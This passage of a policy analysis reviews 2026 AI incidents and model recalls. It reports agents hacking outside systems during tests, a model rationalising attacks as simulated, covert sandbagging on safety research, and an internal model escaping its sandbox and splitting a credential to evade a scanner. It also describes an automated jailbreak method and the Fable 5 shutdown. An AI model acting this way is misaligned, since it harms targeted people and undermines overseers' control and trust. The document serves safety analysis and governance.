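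| OpenAI's tests | Research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol: anyone. Research model: OpenAI only | Cyber refusals reduced; production safeguards and reasoning monitors not applied | Servers compromised at Hugging Face; some private data taken |
| Anthropic's tests | Mythos 5; Opus 4.7; early Opus 4.6; research model | Opus 4.7: anyone. Mythos 5: vetted organisations. Others: Anthropic and its testers | Cyber safeguards | Outside systems entered; user data taken and records deleted in one case |
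| UK AISI's tests | Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | As above | Cyber classifiers | None found |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating these incidents as one problem. OpenAI's agents had broken out, Anthropic's and Meta's had been connected by accident, and UK AISI had opened the connection itself. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

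### Whether the models knew the targets were real

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

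In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK AISI incident in a simulation and found the same pattern. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. AISI (2026) adds that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

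This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that clear evidence made the model stop. The results may differ because a model can more easily dismiss a statement in its instructions as part of the exercise than something it has found for itself. Either way, a developer can't rely on a written warning to keep such a model away from real targets.

Anthropic had stressed that Claude never tried to hide its actions in the four earlier intrusions, but it could not say that about the UK AISI incident. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe.

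Anthropic tested which safeguards would have caught its own incidents and found that simple ones did better than subtle ones. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. New monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

Newer models behave better but still take harmful actions in tests. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. AISI had found in July that more capable models did not cheat more often in its tests, and it thinks the details of training matter more than capability. If so, developers can reduce this behaviour without making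 their models less capable.

### Poor work on safety research

OpenAI staff noticed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance during ordinary work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that they saw the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no difference between the two.

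The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks, for example, involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. Astra instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The company did not find the exact cause.

This finding supports OpenAI's warning, on the day it released Astra, that it would probably be unable to catch secret underperformance reliably. It is a poor reason to withdraw Astra from customers, since few of them do the kind of research it concerns. But it gives OpenAI good reason to check Astra's safety research before relying on it, including any research meant to show that the next model is safe.

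### What the record can't show

Companies can count only the misuse they detect. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and these presumably overrepresent careless attackers. The covert biology platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations, which made its content much harder to examine. A rising number of published cases could mean more misuse or better detection. The companies also decide which cases to publish, although METR and Redwood Research have independently investigated the Hugging Face incident and METR has begun investigating Anthropic's.

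The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic first said in May 2025 that it could not rule out serious help with biological weapons, about 18 months before December 2026. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year, which almost anyone would consider intolerable. The chance of getting through those 18 months without one would still have been

0.9^1.5 ≈ 85%

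Even if the risk of a catastrophe had been 50% a year, there would have been about a 35% chance of seeing none in a year and a half. Going that long without one therefore doesn't show whether the risk is tolerable or terrible. The record is better evidence about ordinary cybercrime, which happens often enough for incidents to be counted.

The test incidents are also hard to turn into rates. Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but most of the UK AISI cases came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts the first had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, the figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

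Ordinary customers rarely recreate the conditions of these tests, in which a model was told to hack something, had no cyber safeguards and was sometimes given a task it could not solve. UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. The results are more relevant to vetted security teams, who use models such as Mythos with fewer restrictions and give them hacking tasks.

### Forecasts that held up and forecasts that failed

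Anthropic's 2025 decision to leave Claude Sonnet 4 under its weaker protections looks defensible after the bird flu case. A determined researcher chose that model because classifiers blocked the work on stronger models, and seems to have got little from it. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol also looks sensible, since agents in the Hugging Face incident found and exploited unknown flaws in a real company's systems. The research model did most of the finding and exploiting, but OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to Sol.

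Forecasts of how models would behave did worse. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it later raised its overall risk rating. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether the environment was real. UK AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

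The known break-ins by models acting without permission happened during testing, which both companies had treated as the safe stage for finding out what a model might do before the public could use it. Some of the models responsible were never on sale. Withdrawing products from customers would not have prevented any of these attacks, but a properly isolated test network might have stopped most of them.

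## Models that were suspended, paused or held back

The US government forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after their release. No other government had acted so drastically on a finding about a frontier model already in public use. In most other cases, developers held back unreleased models or delayed training new ones.

### The June 2026 shutdown

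Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the company's strongest safeguards, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and several private firms helped the company test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The Commerce Department ordered the shutdown days after the launch, though The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the department had approved the release.

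Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable in the same week and found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic.

The government learned of the jailbreak partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so, but also expressed concern about the cyber abilities of all frontier models.

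Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises Politico's reporting. On Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull the model, according to a person familiar with the company cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A formal directive followed at 5:21 pm, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

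American citizens could have kept using both models under this order. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone by 10 pm. Its other models stayed available.

### Why the government acted

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X, saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to The Hacker News. Officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort.

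The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion can't be given much weight, because the report relies on a single anonymous source and no evidence has been published.

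One dispute was over Anthropic's customers. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. They also report, from the same source, that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

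Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Sacks denied any connection, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited the shutdown as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a congressional committee in July. Kessler said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Kessler also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because the procedure did not require it. The government does not appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerned Amazon's jailbreak,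 the customer list or the abilities of the underlying model.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that no company could meet the standard set by the order. On 12 June, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It warned that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the rule to every developer.

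Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it named could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but competitors and officials could repeat it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

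Anthropic was probably too generous to itself when it called the exposed behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Soon after Fable returned, the company published a list of what the model's classifiers should block, with requests sorted into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses that security professionals also need, low-risk uses, and harmless ones. Developing an exploit is in the high-risk category, while finding a flaw that other models can find is low-risk. Fable wrote at least one exploit demonstration, so the safeguard had failed at something Anthropic meant it to do, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new.

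CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites other evidence that determined testers could get past Fable's safeguards. According to Fable's model card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's jailbreak worked for only some requests, but that jailbreak still gave officials a better reason for concern than Amazon's finding did.

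The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues for intervention on the grounds that, if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model could threaten national security much as Mythos would. This argument is sound, but Amazon's jailbreak did not show that anyone could reach Mythos's full abilities.

### The repair and the models' return

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of organisations at more than 100, made up of American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved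 the right to change the list at any time, and that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as basing the decision on the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach hostile users. Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

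Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well Fable would withstand a method that nobody has reported.

CAISI tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the repair, and its researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. CAISI does not appear to have published this verdict, so Anthropic may have left out qualifications. If the account is accurate, it considerably weakens the case for the shutdown, because Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, and the safeguards it praised included those in place on the day of the order.

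### Did the finding justify a shutdown?

As described in the opening section, the case for withdrawing a model depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether the model adds to what attackers already have, whether a milder response would be enough, and what legitimate users would lose.

The remaining risk is the hardest to judge. Fable's safeguards had withstood extensive testing, and Anthropic was monitoring for misuse, under a rule that let it keep customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. But an outside team bypassed the safeguards within days of the launch, and nobody could say how long it would take to find a more serious bypass. The government has not said what level of risk it would accept. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current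 model.

The jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout the shutdown, and nobody could recall Kimi K2.7. The earlier calculation's *m*, the share of the harm that attackers could not cause with a substitute, was therefore close to zero for the tasks Amazon demonstrated. It would have been much higher for Mythos's full abilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were left alone because none had reached Mythos's level. Mythos's greater abilities are a reason to hold Fable's safeguards to a higher standard, but they don't make a jailbreak that exposed only ordinary abilities more dangerous.

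Several milder responses were available. Anthropic could have kept Fable online while it trained the new classifier that it eventually trained with the model offline. If officials thought the gap was too dangerous in the meantime, they could have asked the company to send all software security requests to Opus 4.8, which already answered the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. Security experts told the Financial Times that a proper fix would take weeks, so with a 90-minute deadline Anthropic could only take the model down or defy the government.

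Including Mythos 5 in the order made even less sense as a response to the jailbreak, because Mythos had fewer safeguards by design and vetted defenders had no need to break them. Worries about a Korean company or Chinese spies would explain why officials included it, but the government could have addressed those worries by removing customers from the list.

The shutdown was disruptive, though most users had a substitute. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, who could fall back on Opus 4.8. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Mythos was harder to replace. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that the order cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model to strengthen their cyber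 defences. Several European politicians concluded that their countries should not depend on technology that the US government could switch off.

A suspension of a few days might still have been defensible. Officials had a report from a credible company about a model whose maker had warned of its dangers, and they could not immediately tell how serious the problem was. Checking whether GPT-5.5 could do the same tasks would have taken little time, and Anthropic had made that comparison by the evening of 12 June. Once the government could confirm the result, the public evidence supported repairing a classifier but no longer keeping the model offline. Only evidence the government has kept secret could justify the full 19 days.

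### Proposals for grading jailbreaks

Both sides lacked an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one. They need one because people will keep finding jailbreaks. According to CNAS, the automated jailbreaking technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026 starts with harmful requests that the model refuses, then adds random distortions to the text until some get through. A program adjusts the attack to raise the share that gets through while gradually removing the distortions, until the original requests work. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

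Anthropic drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
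- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker no new ability, the assessment stops and the level is zero.

Anthropic illustrates this last rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

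On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also get a zero. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives that score, having just lost its best product for 19 days. The rule is still a reasonable measure of marginal risk, and officials could apply it to evidence that Anthropic dislikes. But like other measures of marginal risk, it can keep giving jailbreaks low scores while the total danger grows, because the baseline rises with every new model.

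CNAS proposes that the government grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, and test them on models from across the industry. They would judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it works in long agentic tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the material it produces is, and how many people could use it. The response would depend on the grade, ranging from a patch, through broader repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

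The CNAS proposal is better suited than Anthropic's scale to deciding on a withdrawal. It leaves the judgement to people who don't sell the model, and it includes withdrawal among the possible responses. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises only to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But Anthropic's scale has clearer scoring rules, while CNAS leaves the rules to the agencies. CAISI could combine the two by applying a published scale and showing its reasoning. In June, officials could have used that process to learn within days whether Amazon's finding was specific to Fable.

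A standing process might also protect people who report problems. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Researchers may hesitate to report a problem if doing so can take a partner's model off the market within a day.

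### Other pauses and delayed releases

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. This was OpenAI's clearest voluntary recall, and it concerned the model's manner rather than its ability to help with weapons or attacks. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later. It later said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it had released the update because other tests and trial users' reactions were good. The recall caused little disruption because OpenAI could switch back to the old version.

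Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its capabilities. It gave the model first to 12 technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more companies, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers acquired similar tools. Anthropic first released a model of this class to the public in June, when it launched Fable 5 with new safeguards. It restricted access to Mythos Preview but kept the model in service for a growing list of customers.

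OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The government had asked it to start with such a group, reportedly because of similar worries about cyberattacks. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It released the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, more widely in July.

OpenAI had more direct evidence when it paused internal models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff told it to post the results of one experiment only on the company's internal chat system. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results publicly on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential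 in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI stopped using the model internally after such incidents.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause it. When staff replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company disclosed the pause on 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, and did not say how long it lasted. Acting after an incident can also be too late. After the leak to GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already copied the method, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it.

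OpenAI paused much more of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, which now takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The company said the stricter security had caused great cost and delays to its research.

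The pause helped delay GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time for safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

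| Case | Who acted | Evidence | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | OpenAI | Flattering behaviour after release | Permanent recall after about three days in full use | OpenAI restored the previous version |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | About two months | Public release of Fable 5 with safeguards |
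| Long-running internal model (disclosed July 2026) | OpenAI | Escapes from its test environment during internal use | Not disclosed | New training and monitoring |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the ban to all users | Amazon's jailbreak and an unpublished government evaluation | 19 days | New classifier and commitments to the government |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | As for Fable 5 | As for Fable 5 | 14 days for approved American organisations | Government approval of a list of users |
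| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Reported concerns about cyberattack | From 26 June until July | Wider release |
| Training of new models (July 2026) | OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI | Possible, later confirmed, Critical cyber ability | About four weeks from the announcement | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |

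Italy's actions against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 don't belong in the table. Its data protection authority objected to how the companies handled personal data and made no finding about dangerous abilities.

### Why developers rarely recall a released model

Only the GPT-4o update and the two Claude models in the table were withdrawn after release. OpenAI could reverse the update almost at once, and the government forced the withdrawal of the Claude models. No developer in these cases voluntarily withdrew a released frontier model because it might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

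The most obvious reason is that a recall imposes losses on people who had no part in the decision. It also shows customers that the company's next model might disappear too. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, it put off its own sales by some weeks, but no customer's software stopped working. Waiting is the cautious choice before a release, but a company that withdraws a model afterwards has to justify taking away something people already use.

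Developers also have more alternatives once a model is on sale. Within days they can add a classifier, ban an account or limit a function, which usually deals with the misuse they have found. Holding a model back is more attractive when the model's own behaviour is the problem, as with OpenAI's long-running internal model, because filtering customers' requests would not correct it and further training takes time.

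Companies run their most thorough assessments just before launch, when the results can still affect the decision. After launch, they learn mostly from scattered reports by users and outside researchers, which are harder to interpret. Amazon's report was one of these, and it took two weeks of work to establish what it meant.

The record may exaggerate the difference. Developers choose which internal pauses to disclose, and announcing one can make a company look responsible. But they may also have kept many others secret. Recalls of popular products really are rare, though, because they could not be kept secret.

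There can be good reasons to avoid recalls, but a company that considers withdrawing a model only before launch will not act on its best evidence, because some dangers appear only when large numbers of people use the model. Holding a model back from customers also does not protect against what it does inside the company, which is where OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox. That pause was effective because OpenAI also stopped its own staff from using the model.

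A slower release would make recalls easier. OpenAI opened Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to admit paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is too short to learn much. Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards within two days of the launch, but Anthropic and the government needed more than two weeks to agree on a response. If Anthropic had limited Fable to a small group of customers for its first month, it could have suspended the model and repaired the classifier before hundreds of millions of people had access.

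## What company policies and laws require when a model is found too risky

When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026, it used export controls, which are designed to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Most developers' policies are also unclear about what should happen to a model already on sale. They set conditions for release and provide for adding or repairing safeguards if something goes wrong later. The main exceptions among policies and laws are a clause in the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026 and European rules that list withdrawal as a possible measure.

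### OpenAI's duty to review its safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is strictest before a release. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or different release conditions. If evidence later suggests that the safeguards are not working, OpenAI promises to check that evidence and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". The framework doesn't specify what happens if the review finds them insufficient.

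OpenAI says it won't deploy a High or Critical model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, which may imply that it would stop selling the model if those safeguards failed. But the promise is about the decision to release. OpenAI could keep the model on sale while it worked on a repair, and its framework sets no deadline for finishing one.

Several people at OpenAI can withdraw a model. The advisory group has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. The chief executive or a delegate can act without waiting for the group, and the board can reverse the decision and order a different course. The framework does not describe any circumstances in which they must withdraw a model.

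According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The commentary still expresses only limited concern about hosted models, on the grounds that a developer can take them down and that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything worse. This depends on the company noticing the misuse and acting on it. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its contractors were using models without biology classifiers, and OpenAI has no rule requiring it to act.

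OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, under the conditions described in the opening section. Whenever its advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. Both provisions are based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, so neither would lead OpenAI to withdraw a model because the total risk had become too high.

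The framework's firmest rule is that if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it adopted this version in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical before that update. On 18 August 2026, when OpenAI already suspected that Astra was Critical, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a complete rewrite. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after the announcement, apparently without having published the new version.

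OpenAI paused some of Astra's training. On 1 September, it described the safeguards it thought a Critical model needed, and it can therefore argue that it specified them before the release. But OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so outsiders could not compare them with a standard written in advance.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules for models still in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. At the time, the company was still working on a framework to codify this. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model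 safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI has stopped work under these rules, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures all apply to unreleased models. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework or a rule for when it would stop a model that customers already use.

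OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, comes closer to such a rule. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy it unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

Under the same policy, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. If it published those conditions for Astra, customers and regulators would know in advance what kind of failure should make the company reconsider. But the policy does not commit OpenAI to withdrawing the model if one of those conditions occurs. OpenAI promises to investigate incidents after release, contain the harm where necessary, and make longer-term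 repairs.

### Anthropic's old clause and Google's framework

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, covered what the company would do if a deployed model turned out to be more capable than it had thought. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving current customers. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model from them.

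The second version, in force from October 2024, was more definite. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company had to use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model in a particular field. If those were not enough, Anthropic had to "de-deploy" the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The model could return once the proper safeguards were ready. If Anthropic could not protect the model's weights adequately, it had to delete them.

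Anthropic's policy required the company to withdraw a model in some cases. It put milder measures first and included a condition for ending the withdrawal, which the US government's June 2026 order did not do publicly. The policy's main weakness was that Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decided whether the interim measures were good enough.

The old policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. GovAI explains that the first version required an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Its duty to withdraw a model therefore depended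 partly on how its competitors behaved.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It committed itself to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, and to matching a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. Stronger security against theft by governments became a recommendation for the industry, as did the requirement that developers of more dangerous models give a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

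The new version also dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. GovAI thinks it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but this commits it to little, because any company is free to stop work on its own product. The policy changes Anthropic announced in late April and May did not restore the commitment to pause.

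Anthropic justified the change mainly with its usual argument against pausing while other developers continue. It added that falling behind would cause it to lose its ability to do useful safety research. GovAI largely accepts this and prefers an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But it points out that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable while defending a release would attract far less attention.

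The argument applies much better to pausing development than to withdrawing a model. A company that takes a released model offline for a few weeks can keep training the next one and using the withdrawn one for research. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June and still released several stronger models by November. A longer withdrawal would cost more, and customers might leave for good. Even so, Anthropic could have dropped its commitment to pause development and kept a duty to suspend a public model whose safeguards had failed.

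Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's in this respect. It requires the company to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are under control, before it makes a model with a critical capability generally available. The company then reviews the argument and may update the safeguards. In its September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and in April 2026 it added more capability levels in some fields. The framework does not appear to require the company to withdraw a released model if it later judges the risk unacceptable.

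### The European power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a model already on the market comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back or disabling it for people who already have it. A developer can do both with a hosted model by closing access. Withdrawing an open-weight model could stop official downloads, but the developer could not recall every copy.

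The Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate". It can order extra safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. The article does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal or recall, although these are more severe measures. Any measure would still have to be proportionate under the general principles of EU law, so the Commission would find it hard to justify a recall if a new classifier would reduce the risk enough.

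The Act encourages a negotiated solution but does not require one. Under Article 93, the Commission's AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting any action. If the company offers to reduce the risk during this dialogue, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter.

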